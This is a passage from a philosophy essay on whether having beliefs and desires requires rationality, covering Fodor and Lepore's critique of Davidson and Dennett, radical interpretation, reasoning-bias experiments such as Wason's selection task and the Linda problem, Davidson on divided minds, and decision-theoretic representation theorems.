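The interpreter could avoid all this by noting only that the player moves his queen to a certain square whenever a pawn stands there. But that would be a generalisation about how pieces move, and it wouldn't attribute any beliefs or desires to him. Fodor and Lepore foresee the objection that such predictions work only against a background of presumed rationality. They reply that this claim needs an argument and that nobody has yet given one. The chess case supplies an argument, but only for the modest conclusion that the interpreter relies on mostly sensible play when she describes the player's mistake. It doesn't show that a player without such a background is impossible.

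The moon looks larger near the horizon than high in the sky. Psychologists are unsure whether this illusion involves unconscious inference, so nobody can say how rational the process behind it is. Yet anyone can predict that a stranger who looks at a low moon will see it as large. This case is better for Fodor and Lepore, because the prediction concerns how something looks to a person and doesn't depend on whether it ought to look that way. But it isn't a case of irrational belief, since people who know about the illusion still see a large moon without concluding that it has grown. The evidence for the law also came largely from what people say about the moon, and whoever collected it had to assume that by "larger" they meant larger.

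The newsboy in the third example intends to deliver tomorrow's paper. His customers can predict that it will arrive because he reliably does what he intends, and they need not imagine him weighing costs and benefits. Fodor and Lepore add that people normally infer the reason from the regularity, rather than the reverse. A customer who notices that the paper always comes may conclude that the boy probably has some good reason for bringing it. They compare such customers to sailors on the American Atlantic coast, who can predict that the summer wind will blow from its usual direction in fair weather, although few know why.

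This is a fair point about what goes through people's heads when they make predictions. It is less clear that the newsboy law is independent of rationality, because doing what one intends is a large part of being rational. If the boy regularly went fishing instead of delivering the paper, though nothing had stopped him and he hadn't changed his mind, his customers would start to doubt that he had ever intended to deliver it. Davidson said much the same about the woman who supposedly expects rain and hangs out her washing.

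### Who begs the question?

Fodor and Lepore conclude that the predictive argument begs the question against intentional laws. Dennett doesn't contest the charge. He says he had thought the idea of such laws too obviously mistaken to need an argument, but he then gives some reasons for his opinion.

One supposed law is that whoever believes that five is greater than three also believes that three is less than five. Nobody would attribute only one of these beliefs to a person, so this looks like a rule for interpreters rather than a discovery about people. A law unrelated to rationality would be more like "everyone who wants to go to Paris thinks that candy makes a better Valentine's present than flowers". Dennett has never seen a plausible law of that kind. He suspects that the plausible ones are approximations to norms, such as the generalisation that people mostly believe there is a cow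 in front of them when they ought to.

The newsboy law fits this suspicion well, but the moon illusion does not, since there is no norm that people ought to see the low moon as large. Dennett attributes the illusion to the design of the visual system, whose other benefits outweigh it. He explains the knight-fork player similarly, by a bias in how the player decides which lines of play to ignore. He says such facts about design concern how a creature implements abilities that we can describe only by presupposing rationality. He may be right, but someone who predicts how the moon will look to a stranger is still attributing an intentional state without working out what would be rational. So Dennett has to give up the claim that every such prediction depends on a norm, and claim only that the norms apply to the creature's abilities as a whole.

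Davidson can't defend the rationality requirement with his argument against strict psychological laws, because that argument assumes the requirement. Fodor and Lepore are right that such a defense would be circular.

Fodor and Lepore may be closer to Davidson on psychological laws than they seem. They accept that intentional laws would hold only other things being equal, and he always allowed rough generalisations about the mind, which are enough to predict that the newspaper will be delivered. The two sides disagree about why a state counts as an intention to deliver it. If the state counts only because it fits into a largely rational pattern, then the newsboy law presupposes rationality even though the newsboy's customers never think about it. Fodor and Lepore haven't shown that this is wrong, so offering their laws as proof that the requirement is false would beg the question against Davidson,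 just as he would be begging it against them.

But they don't need such a proof to defeat the predictive argument. Dennett claimed that prediction is impossible without assuming rationality, and an objector can block this by describing an alternative he hasn't ruled out. To refute the requirement itself, they would need a convincing case of a creature that has beliefs and is not largely rational, but the chess player, the moon-gazer and the newsboy are all fairly sensible people. Fodor and Lepore conclude only that, for all anyone has shown, one might as well be an intentional realist who thinks a creature can have beliefs one at a time.

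Dennett argues against that view by imagining that someone installs the belief that snow is white in a person who has never heard of winter. The person now says "snow is white", but he doesn't know that snow is cold or frozen, and he can't tell it from bubble gum. It does seem wrong to say that he believes snow is white, but the reason is that he lacks other beliefs about snow. The example therefore supports the claim that beliefs come in groups. It would take a further argument to show that the groups must be largely rational.

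### Is radical interpretation possible?

Davidson's argument that most beliefs are true began from the claim that an interpreter could understand any speaker from public evidence alone. Fodor and Lepore attack this claim in *Holism* and another paper, *Is Radical Interpretation Possible?* *Problemas con la crítica de Fodor y Lepore al holismo semántico* (Arango, 2020) reconstructs the argument in *Holism* and then defends Davidson.

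Quine and Davidson thought that radical interpretation obviously happens, because linguists decipher unknown languages and children learn their first one. On that view, if radical interpretation is impossible without the principle of charity, the linguists' success shows that charity is correct. Fodor and Lepore deny that either the linguist or the child is a radical interpreter. The linguist already knows a lot about other human languages, and she uses that knowledge, as well as the speaker's behaviour, to choose between rival theories. If people learn languages only with the help of extra knowledge or natural dispositions, their success doesn't show that anyone could do it from behaviour and charity alone.

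Arango replies that Davidson only forbids the interpreter to start with facts about what expressions in the language being interpreted mean, and that she may know as much as she likes about language in general. Ludwig thinks the rules also exclude general knowledge about the kind of psychology the speaker has. This stricter reading suits Davidson's purposes better, because if the interpreter may draw on what she knows about human beings, her success with humans is little evidence about every possible speaker.

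Fodor and Lepore also argue that charity does no work in Davidson's own procedure. His interpreter of German proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and it is raining near him.
2. After many such observations: German speakers hold "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining near them.
3. So "Es regnet" is true, when a German speaker says it, if and only if it is raining near the speaker.

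As Arango reports, Fodor and Lepore treat the generalisation about German speakers as a law that its instances support, and they think the interpreter can infer the truth conditions directly from it. Arango concedes that charity has no specific role in that inference, but thinks the interpreter needs it earlier, when gathering the observations. It seems to me that the interpreter needs charity for the inference, not for gathering the observations.

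The observations record only what Kurt holds true and what the weather is like. To move from what speakers *hold* true to what *is* true, the interpreter assumes they are usually right.

In his review of Davidson in the London Review of Books, Fodor gives the example of Paul, who says "mouse" mostly when there is a ball of dust under the furniture, because he mistakes dust balls for mice. An interpreter who knows that they are dust and applies the procedure will conclude that "mouse" is Paul's word for a ball of dust. So the procedure does rely on charity, and here charity gives the wrong answer. If Paul also sets traps and puts down cheese, the interpreter would do better to credit him with false beliefs that make sense of what he does.

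Fodor uses the example to argue that successful interpretation doesn't guarantee truth. If the interpreter, Peter, makes the same mistake about the dust as the speaker, he will translate "mouse" correctly and both men will be wrong. Davidson had replied to this kind of worry by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world and, using the same method, would find the speaker mostly right. Fodor objects in the London Review of Books that such an interpreter would mistranslate every false thing the speaker said.

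He also asks why every language should be open to interpretation. Perhaps a creature could use a language only for private reasoning, as Fodor thinks people use their inborn inner code. Nobody assumes that astronomers must be able to get the evidence they need about the origin of the universe, and he asks why evidence about meaning should be different.

Davidson concedes a surprising amount in his reply to Fodor and Lepore, which *Radical Misinterpretation* (Lepore and Ludwig 2007) quotes at length. He denies having argued that every language is open to radical interpretation, or even that every language can be understood by someone other than its user, since somebody might have an unbreakable private code. He writes of the radical interpretation of natural languages, "I have argued only that it *is* possible."

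This answers the objection about private codes, but it considerably limits what Davidson can conclude. If no interpreter could understand some speakers, he can't infer that *every* speaker's beliefs are mostly true from what an interpreter needs to assume. Only his argument that an incoherent pattern contains no beliefs would be unaffected. Byrne finds most of the reply compatible with the interpretivism he attributes to Davidson, but he calls the passage containing this denial "glaringly recalcitrant". Lepore and Ludwig likewise cite passages in which Davidson says that observable behaviour entirely determines meaning, and that whatever his methods could not discover is not thought or talk. They think much of the interest of his project depends on this stronger claim.

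### Is behaviour enough evidence?

Lepore and Ludwig therefore ask whether a radical interpreter could learn enough to understand a speaker. On Davidson's view, her position is the basic one and there is no better method to check her results against, so he needs an argument from the nature of language or thought.

One of Davidson's arguments starts from the idea that having beliefs requires having the concept of error. He says a creature can have that concept only if it has some use for it, which it does only when it communicates with others and has to make sense of what they say. Lepore and Ludwig doubt that communication is the only use. A creature might find that one of its own earlier beliefs was mistaken, or explain another animal's behaviour by supposing that the animal was mistaken. They conclude that Davidson hasn't shown that every thinker must communicate with others, let alone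 that a radical interpreter could understand every thinker.

Fodor and Lepore also argue directly that the interpreter would fail, in an argument Ludwig summarises in a reply to commentators. She looks for correlations between the sentences a speaker holds true and the conditions around him, but she will always find too many. When Kurt says "Es regnet", it is raining, but drops are also hitting the roof, light is reaching his eyes in a certain pattern, and his retinas are responding to it. More observation will separate some of these conditions, since Kurt can go out into a field with no roof. But some links in the causal chain will occur together in everything she observes. Each correlation gives her a different starting point for a theory of what his words mean, and the principle of charity doesn't help her choose between them, because Kurt's sentence is true on all of them.

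Davidson would say that the surplus is harmless, and that rival interpretations are like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The higher number is twice the lower in Celsius and only 1.36 times the lower in Fahrenheit, but both pairs describe the same temperatures. Numbers have more structure than ordinary temperature scales use, and the ratio between two readings is part of that unused structure.

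Ludwig argues that this comparison fails for language. It would work only if the interpreter's language drew distinctions that the speaker's could not, as numbers have features that temperature scales ignore. But the speaker might speak the interpreter's own language. The interpreter knows that by "it's raining" she means something about the weather and not about anyone's retinas. If Kurt's language is as rich as hers, there is a difference between his meaning one and his meaning the other, but she can't determine from the evidence which he means. In the terms used earlier, his meaning is underdetermined and not indeterminate. The argument assumes that she knows what she means independently of observing her own behaviour, and Davidson's defenders may well dispute how much that knowledge can show.

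Rawling, a former student of Davidson's, reaches a similar conclusion. He imagines two castaways with no common language. One of them moves her hand, and her behaviour fits the interpretation that she is signalling as well as the interpretation that she is just scratching. The interpretations differ in which beliefs and desires they attribute to her, and even in how many. When people switch from feet to metres, the objects they measure stay the same, but when an interpreter switches between these interpretations, Rawling thinks that only the castaway's dispositions to behave stay the same. He infers that if beliefs are nothing more than what a radical interpreter could recover, there are no beliefs, and so the principle of charity has nothing to apply to.

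That inference looks too quick. Every acceptable interpretation of the castaway might attribute to her thirst and a desire to get off the island, and an interpretivist could say that she definitely has the attitudes they all attribute to her. Ludwig suggests another way to keep charity, which is to require each interpretation to make most of the beliefs *it* attributes true, without assuming that different interpretations pick out the same beliefs. This makes charity consistent with there being many interpretations, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

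Fodor and Lepore argued that an interpreter might not need to assume rationality. If Lepore and Ludwig are right, she could assume it and still not find out what a speaker thinks, even if the speaker were perfectly rational and had only true beliefs.

Ludwig thinks interpretation might succeed if the interpreter could also assume that speakers resemble her in certain psychological respects. Lepore and Ludwig point out that she knows her own mind and knows that other people belong to the same species, so she has some reason to expect their minds to work as hers does. With this assumption, she could set aside the idea that Kurt is talking about his retinas, since people rarely do, and she would expect the low moon to look large to him because it looks large to her. But the assumption depends on biological facts about humans, so she would have no such reason to rely on it with a Martian.

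## How irrational can an agent be and still have beliefs and goals?

Fodor and Lepore's chess player, moon-gazer and newsboy were sensible people with at most one oddity each. Since the 1960s, psychologists have found that sensible people also reason badly in predictable ways, and on some problems nearly everyone gets the answer wrong. If having beliefs required perfect rationality, these people would have no beliefs, but they clearly do. A defender of the rationality requirement therefore has to say how much rationality is enough.

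### Three experiments

Peter Wason devised the selection task in 1966. He showed people four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, and told them that every card had a letter on one side and a number on the other. He asked which cards they would need to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Turning over the 4 is pointless, since the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind it. Johnson-Laird and Wason (1970) pooled four early experiments with 128 participants. Of these, 59 chose the equivalent of E and 4, 42 chose only the E, and 5 gave the right answer.

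People do much better with some other rules of the same form. Griggs and Cox (1982) asked 40 students in Florida to imagine they were police officers checking that anyone who drank beer was over 19. Twenty-nine correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, though none solved a version with letters and numbers.

Oaksford and Chater (1994) argued that even the popular wrong answer can be sensible. Suppose someone wants to know whether a rare food makes people ill. They can learn a lot by asking people who ate it whether they are ill, and by asking ill people what they ate. They would learn little by asking healthy people what they ate, because nearly all of them will have eaten something else. On this account, if participants treat Wason's rule as a general claim about rare things, turning over the E and the 4 is a good way to learn about it, although Wason was asking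 a different question.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, 31, single, outspoken and very bright, who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second. But the second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the researchers asked another group which statement they would rather bet on to win $10, 56 percent still chose the second.

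Perhaps some of these people took "bank teller" to mean a teller who isn't a feminist, or took "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Fiedler (1988) asked instead how many of 100 people who fitted the description would be tellers, and how many would be feminist tellers. The error rate fell from 91 percent to 22 percent. Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman, who disagreed about the problem, ran new experiments with Barbara Mellers as a neutral arbiter, and still found the error with some wordings of this kind (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). So the wording explains much of the effect, but probably not all of it.

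Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) concerns choice, and so bears more directly on goals. His five gambles ran from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize. He drew the chances as shaded parts of a circle, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. After a preliminary session with 18 students, he picked the eight who seemed most likely to be inconsistent and had them choose between each pair 20 times over five weeks. Most of them tended to prefer the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours but the better chance when the gambles were far apart, so their preferences formed a cycle. None of them noticed, and some firmly denied that they could have done this.

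This last detail fits Davidson's view that people who violate transitivity are going against their own standards. But the evidence for the cycles is weaker than it looks. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) reanalysed the data with a better statistical test and found a significant violation in only one of the eight students. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) pointed out that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if her preferences are transitive at every moment. Suppose that she ranks three gambles *a*, *b*, *c* on one day, *b*, *c*, *a* on the next, and *c*, *a*, *b* on the third. She then prefers *a* to *b* on two of the three days, *b* to *c* on two, and *c* to *a* on two. Regenwetter and his colleagues found that changing preferences of this kind could explain the results of many experiments designed to produce intransitive choices. Anchoring and preference reversals are better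 evidence that people choose inconsistently.

### Could people lack the ability to reason well?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), argued that no experiment could show that normal people lack the ability to reason correctly. Behavioral and Brain Sciences (1981) printed his article with commentaries by Wason, Kahneman and Tversky, among others. His argument goes roughly like this:

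1. A theory of how people ought to reason has to rest on people's intuitions about which inferences are good, since there is nothing else to test it against.
2. Those same intuitions reveal people's underlying ability to reason.
3. So the ability of normal people must match the correct theory, and their mistakes come from something that interferes with it.

Cohen relied on a comparison with grammar. English speakers often produce garbled sentences, but no linguist concludes that they don't know English. He thought that some experiments revealed real illusions, comparable to optical ones, that others tested only whether people had been taught the relevant material, and that in others the experimenters had applied the wrong standard.

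Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, reply that the comparison between reasoning and grammar fails. Everyone who speaks a language knows its grammar almost by definition, but university students vary greatly in how well they reason about statistics, and they improve with training. The standards for statistical reasoning also improve, as they did when mathematicians developed probability theory in the seventeenth century, but nobody would say that English grammar has improved in that way.

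One example comes from Kahneman and Tversky, who asked about two hospitals, with an average of 15 and 45 births a day. People thought the small hospital was no more likely than the large one to have an unusual proportion of boys. In fact, if boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60 percent of the babies will be boys on about 15 percent of days with 15 births, but on only about 7 percent of days with 45.

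Cohen could answer that training only brings out an ability people already had, but being able to learn something, such as French, doesn't mean already knowing it. Tversky and Kahneman also gave 58 people two arguments about Linda, one explaining that all feminist tellers are tellers and the other saying that she resembles a feminist more than a teller. Sixty-five percent found the second argument more convincing, though it is the bad one. If their intuitions support that argument, those intuitions can't be what makes the rule of probability correct.

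Still, Cohen was right that anyone who calls a participant irrational needs a standard, and that experimenters can pick the wrong one. If Oaksford and Chater's account of the card task is right, experimenters picked the wrong standard for that task.

### Which mistakes threaten attribution?

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, argues that people can have beliefs and desires even if they really do lack some reasoning abilities. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little in change, she assumes he is bad at sums, not that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. Dennett's ideal of rationality requires a believer to believe everything that follows from its beliefs, which would make it impossible to describe the boy's mistake coherently.

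Stich contrasts two employees at a factory that has had an accident. Oscar, an engineer, had data which logically implied that an explosion was likely, but nobody could have seen this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. We can easily say what Oscar believed, and excuse him. Otto, the other employee, had to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. He says he remembered the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. His account is hard to accept, and an investigator would start looking for a hidden motive. Both men missed something that follows from their beliefs, but only Otto's lapse makes people doubt that he had the beliefs he claims.

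According to Stich, this is because people measure others against themselves and not against an ideal. When a speaker says that someone believes it is raining, she means that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead her to say "it is raining" sincerely. How similar the two states are depends partly on which inferences each person would draw. Everybody has made mistakes like the boy's, so they don't make him seem very different, but hardly anyone can imagine making Otto's.

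Richard Grandy had proposed a rule along these lines in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). Under his principle of humanity, an interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires whose relations to one another and to the world are as similar as possible to those of her own. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." Paul can see a man with a martini glass, but the glass contains water and the man isn't a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is a philosopher out in the garden. An interpreter who just wanted to make Paul's beliefs true would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. But Paul has no way of knowing about that man, so it is much better to credit him with a false belief about the man in front of him, which anyone in his position might have had.

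The principle of humanity handles ordinary mistakes better than the principle of charity does, and it lets an interpreter expect the Linda error from someone who has never studied probability. Its weakness is that it relies on the interpreter's own psychology. Stich accepts that very strange people can't be described in this way. But a creature may have beliefs even if people can't comfortably describe them in their own words, since another creature of the same sort might find it easy to interpret. So Stich can explain why attribution becomes difficult when someone is extremely irrational without agreeing with Davidson that there is nothing to attribute.

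Thagard and Nisbett approach the matter as a question of method. They distinguish five rules that a social scientist could follow, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not give special prior favour to the view that they are.
3. Do not judge them irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing instead.
4. Judge them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
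5. Never judge them irrational.

They recommend rule 3. In the Linda problem, for example, the psychologist needs evidence that people are judging by resemblance, as well as answers that violate a law of probability, before concluding that they reason badly. She can get that evidence from their answers to other questions. The stronger rules encourage her to invent an excuse for each mistake, and the excuses may be more complicated than the theory that people reason badly.

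Thagard and Nisbett admit that the case for charity is stronger for choices than for inferences, because so many beliefs and desires may lie behind a choice that some unnoticed one could always justify it. If a gambler keeps making bets that lose money, a charitable economist can say that he is paying for amusement. They reply that nobody has to accept this without independent evidence that the gambler is amused. That is reasonable, but someone who says that the gambler only wants money and misjudges the odds also needs evidence about what he wants.

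### How much consistency is possible?

Christopher Cherniak objects that no finite thinker could be ideally rational. One way to check a set of beliefs for consistency is to go through every combination of truth and falsity. If *n* beliefs are logically independent, there are 2ⁿ combinations. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for twenty billion years. It could not finish checking 138 beliefs, which have about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ combinations. There are better methods, but nobody knows one that is quick in every case, and no method can always give an answer for logic that includes "all" and "some".

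Cherniak concludes that an agent must make some, though not necessarily all, of the inferences that are appropriate given what it believes and wants. It must also sometimes remove an inconsistency when one arises, and do some of the things that would serve its desires. *Feasible Inferences* describes the ability to make inferences as having a "cluster structure", meaning that an agent must be able to make some inferences, but for almost any single inference there could be an agent that is unable to make it.

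People's memories also limit how rational they can be. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, Cherniak (1983) argues that judging how rational an action is requires a theory of how the agent's memory works. A person can think about only a few beliefs at once, and the rest are in long-term storage, where they don't interact. His well-known example is a man who knows that flames ignite petrol but strikes a match to see whether his tank is empty. He isn't suicidal, and he would recall the fact if someone asked, but he didn't think of it at the time. People would make fewer such mistakes if they stored all their beliefs together and searched through them before every action, but they would take far too long to do anything.

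This argument refutes the closure principle but not Davidson, who never demanded that much. Cherniak's condition is almost too easy to meet, though, since "some" could mean one inference in a million, and an interpreter could hardly say what such an agent believed. Cherniak needs to add that the agent makes many of the easy and useful inferences. How many is enough depends on how precise the attribution is. A dog needs to make very few for an interpreter to say it wants its walk, but a woman needs to make many more for an interpreter to say she thinks there is a 30 percent chance of rain.

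### Davidson's divided mind

Acting against one's own conclusion is a different kind of failure from missing an inference. Davidson discusses a man who trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out and could hurt somebody. He decides that, all things considered, going back isn't worth the time and trouble, but he gets off the tram and goes back anyway.

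The man went because he wanted to remove a danger, but that doesn't explain why he ignored his own judgement that it would be better not to go. Davidson answers that his desire to move the branch played two roles. It was one of the considerations he weighed, and was outweighed, but it then caused him to disregard his principle of doing what he judges best. The desire was a reason for moving the branch but not a reason against the principle, so a mental state caused something for which it was not a reason.

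One person's desire often causes another person's desire without being a reason for it. If someone grows a beautiful flower because she wants her neighbour to come into the garden, her desire causes him to want a closer look, but it is not his reason for wanting one. Davidson suggests that parts of a single mind can affect one another in the same way. Each part has to be more consistent than the whole and have its own supporting beliefs and desires.

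Davidson explains self-deception in similar terms. In his example, Carlos has failed his driving test twice and knows that the evidence points to a third failure. That thought is painful, so he dwells on his charm and on knowing the examiner until he believes he will pass. He still believes he will probably fail, and this belief keeps him looking for reassurance. According to Davidson, a person can believe something and also believe its negation, but nobody can believe an obvious contradiction while seeing that it is one. Carlos avoids doing so by keeping the two beliefs apart and isolating the principle that he should go by all the evidence.

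Davidson concedes that dividing the mind conflicts with the principle of charity. He thinks the conflict is a matter of degree, because small inconsistencies are intelligible in someone who otherwise makes sense. He also denies that the parts are little people. Carlos's two beliefs about the test must belong to huge, largely identical networks of beliefs about things like driving and examiners, or the two beliefs wouldn't contradict each other.

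Dividing the mind weakens the rationality requirement as a claim about whole people. If an interpreter could add a new division whenever she found a conflict, anybody would count as rational in parts. The shared network limits these divisions, since there can't be a separate compartment for every belief. But Davidson says that he *postulates* a boundary between any obviously conflicting beliefs, and that these boundaries are aids to description which nobody discovers by introspection. They therefore don't explain why Carlos fails to connect his conflicting beliefs. A theory like Cherniak's explains such failures better, because psychologists can find out independently what a person is able to recall at a given moment.

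Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, asks why a part of the mind should have to be rational. He describes a component modelled on Freud's id, which fulfils wishes without regard for evidence. Such a component is a problem for the rationality requirement even if Freud's theory is false, because the requirement is meant to hold for every possible mind. Davidson can still ask what gives the component's states their content. If a wish for food is about food because of how it affects the rest of a fairly sensible person, the example shows only that a part can be very irrational within a rational whole. To refute the requirement, Gibson would need a component whose states had content on their own.

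### A disposition that something can block

The requirement can also be reconciled with people's mistakes if thinkers need only *tend* to reason well. *Normativism defended* (Wedgwood 2007) holds that having a concept involves a disposition to follow certain basic principles of rationality, and, like other dispositions, this one doesn't always show itself. A wine glass is fragile even if packing foam stops it from breaking, and someone who understands "and" may fail to draw an obvious conclusion because she is tired.

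Jonathan Cohen, an editor of the book in which Wedgwood and Georges Rey debated the matter, illustrates the theory in *Introduction* with the concept of conjunction. One part of the concept is what "and" contributes to the truth of a sentence. The other is a principle about its rational use, which says that it is rational to infer "P" from "P and Q", but not "P and Q" from "P" alone. So explaining what the concept is requires saying something about rationality.

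Wedgwood's view helps explain people who deliberately reject a law of logic. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is at one moment both here and not here. Thagard and Nisbett insist that a translator should let him contradict himself, because he used the German words for "and" and "not" in the ordinary way and meant to challenge the principle of contradiction. On Wedgwood's view, Hegel could still have the ordinary concepts of "and" and "not", since he kept a general disposition to use them normally and departed from it because of a theory.

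Rey (2007), in *Resisting normativism in psychology*, rejects the whole approach. We can find out whether fish sleep without judging how good or rational anything is, and he sees no reason why finding out whether someone *thinks* that fish sleep should be different. In Cohen's summary, Rey complains that no one has given a serious account of which principles belong to which concepts, that much of mental life isn't governed by rational norms, and that theories based on such norms are superficial even where they apply. Psychologists routinely attribute contents when they explain fallacies and when they describe perceptual processes that aren't affected by what the person knows. Rey also doubts the intuitions that support Wedgwood's view. We may find it unthinkable that someone could understand "and" without making a certain inference only because the inference is so deeply ingrained in us.

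Wedgwood's view risks excusing any failure of reasoning as a blocked disposition. If a man never infers "P" from "P and Q", someone could always say that he is disposed to but something is in the way. The claim means little unless there is a way to remove the obstacle. Davidson mentions some suitable tests in discussing what it is to accept a principle, such as whether the person does better with more time, with less emotional investment in the answer, or after patient questioning. Nearly everyone would pass these tests for inferences with "and". People who choose the wrong cards in Wason's task can also usually understand the right answer when someone explains it, but they may have just learnt the inference rather than already been disposed to make it.

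Rey makes a strong case that there is no long list of rational principles that every thinker must follow. He is less convincing if he means that rationality has nothing to do with content. A psychologist who says that people judge Linda by resemblance assumes that they understood the description, and her evidence for this is that they responded sensibly to most of it. She can avoid the word "rational" and describe only how the states affect one another. But if the effects that give a state its content are mostly ones that a rational person's states would have, then she is still assuming that people are largely rational, as Davidson claims she must, even if she doesn't describe it that way.

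### What a weak requirement still rules out

The most defensible version of the requirement is therefore that an agent must draw enough of the easy conclusions from its beliefs, and do enough of what would serve its goals, for those beliefs and goals to have the contents they do. The agent may be wrong about probability, have inconsistent preferences, act against its own judgement and hold a few contradictory beliefs. This version still relies on Davidson's premise that content depends on these connections to inference and action, which Rey and other intentional realists can reject.

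An agent can't be completely irrational and still have beliefs and goals. A person couldn't believe that it is about to rain if that belief never affected anything else she thought or did, even when she had plenty of time and every reason to use it. She also couldn't want to stay dry if nothing she did, felt or planned ever made her more likely to stay dry, even though nothing was stopping her. So an interpreter can't explain all of somebody's behaviour by attributing a goal to her and supposing that she fails in every possible way to pursue it.

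But an interpreter who wants to know someone's goals usually has to choose between sensible descriptions, rather than between a sensible one and one as mad as that. The woman who takes her umbrella on clear mornings either likes the shade, or finds the umbrella a burden and carries it out of habit. She is an ordinary, fairly rational person in both cases, so the requirement allows both.

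## Do a rational agent's choices determine its beliefs and desires?

Suppose the woman with the umbrella is perfectly rational. Her credences obey the laws of probability, she revises them correctly when she learns something, and she always chooses an act with the highest expected utility. Taking the umbrella still shows only that her credence in rain multiplied by the disutility of a soaking is greater than 1. But she makes many other choices, and each rules out some combinations of belief and desire. Decision theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, only one combination fits all of an agent's preferences.

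### How a representation theorem works

Decision theorists call these proofs representation theorems. Ramsey produced the first in 1926, and Elliott, in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, builds on his method. Imagine an experimenter who can offer the woman a weekend in Rome next year, a theatre ticket, a book, or nothing. She prefers them in that order, and tomorrow's weather makes no difference to how much she values them. The experimenter then proceeds as follows:

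1. Find an event that she thinks is as likely as not. She might be indifferent between getting the weekend if a coin lands heads (and otherwise nothing) and getting it if the coin lands tails. Since she does want the weekend, her credence in heads must be ½.
2. Use the coin to measure utilities. Let the weekend be worth 1 and nothing be worth 0. If she is indifferent between the ticket and a coin toss for the weekend, the ticket is worth 0.5. If she is indifferent between the book and a coin toss for the ticket, the book is worth 0.25.
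3. Use the utilities to measure other credences. Offer her the weekend if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. If she values this gamble exactly as much as the book, her credence in rain is 0.25.

In general, suppose that a gamble pays *a* if *P* is true and *b* if it is false, and that she prefers *a* to *b*. Then her credence in *P* is

(*U*(gamble) − *U*(*b*)) / (*U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*)).

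Once the experimenter knows that the agent's credence in rain is 0.25, the agent's choice to take the umbrella shows that she dislikes getting soaked more than four times as much as carrying it. The experimenter could find the exact ratio by offering her more gambles in which getting soaked is one of the outcomes.

According to a theorem of this kind, if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they maximise expected utility on exactly one probability function and one utility function (unique apart from its scale and zero point). Some of the axioms, such as transitivity, require consistency. Others guarantee that the agent has enough preferences to measure, for instance by requiring an event to which she gives a credence of exactly ½. Elliott mentions that a 1981 review already covered 28 theorems.

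Leonard Savage (1954) described an act by listing the consequence it would have in each possible state of the world, and he proved that preferences between such acts can determine a unique probability function. Richard Jeffrey's theory (1965) is about preferences between propositions, such as preferring the news that it will snow to the news that it will rain, so it doesn't need artificial gambles. But without further axioms, Ethan Bolker's theorem for the theory yields a whole family of probability and utility functions.

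### Describing an agent as having beliefs

Even the strongest of these theorems proves only that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility with certain credences and utilities, not that she has them. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg pressed this point in 2011. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that the inference is valid only if one adds the premise that having those attitudes just is fitting the description. An interpretivist may accept this premise. An intentional realist could object that a machine might satisfy every axiom by looking up its choices in an enormous table, without believing or wanting anything.

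Lyle Zynda (2000) showed that the description isn't unique either, unless we fix its form. Multiplying the woman's credences of 0.25 in rain and 0.75 in no rain by 9, then adding 1 to each, gives 3.25 and 7.75. These add up to 11, so they break the laws of probability. But if she weights each outcome by the new number minus 1, instead of by a probability, every act scores nine times its expected utility, and she makes the same choices as before.

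The objection that Zynda has only changed the notation, like a person who gives chances out of 100, seems fair here, because the new numbers carry exactly the same information as the old ones. Elliott agrees that some features of a probability function are conventions, such as having 1 as the maximum, but says it is controversial whether the rule for adding probabilities is one of them. Zynda's example still shows that "unique" in these theorems means unique given a certain decision rule and certain restrictions on the functions. To infer the woman's beliefs and desires from the theorem, an observer has to know that she really decides by that rule and that her attitudes have that form.

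This section grants both assumptions, since the question is whether rationality would be enough. David Lewis argued that it would not be.

### Compensating twists

Lewis thought that being roughly rational is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) gives a detailed account of his theory. According to Lewis, beliefs and desires are inner physical states that cause behaviour. A state is the belief that it is raining because it comes close enough to playing the causal role that everyday psychology gives to that belief. Much of this role is rational, in that evidence changes people's beliefs in sensible ways, and their beliefs and desires lead them to act sensibly. Lewis considered Bayesian decision theory a good idealised model of the role, but everyday psychology credits people with only "a modicum of rationality".

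What matters on this theory is the role that a state typically plays in creatures of the relevant kind. A man called Karl could believe himself a fool even if the best interpretation of his own behaviour didn't include that belief, because he might be in a state that typically plays that role in other people. In this respect Lewis is closer to intentional realism than Davidson is. (David Chalmers has recently drawn on Lewis's ideas to ask what AI systems believe and want.)

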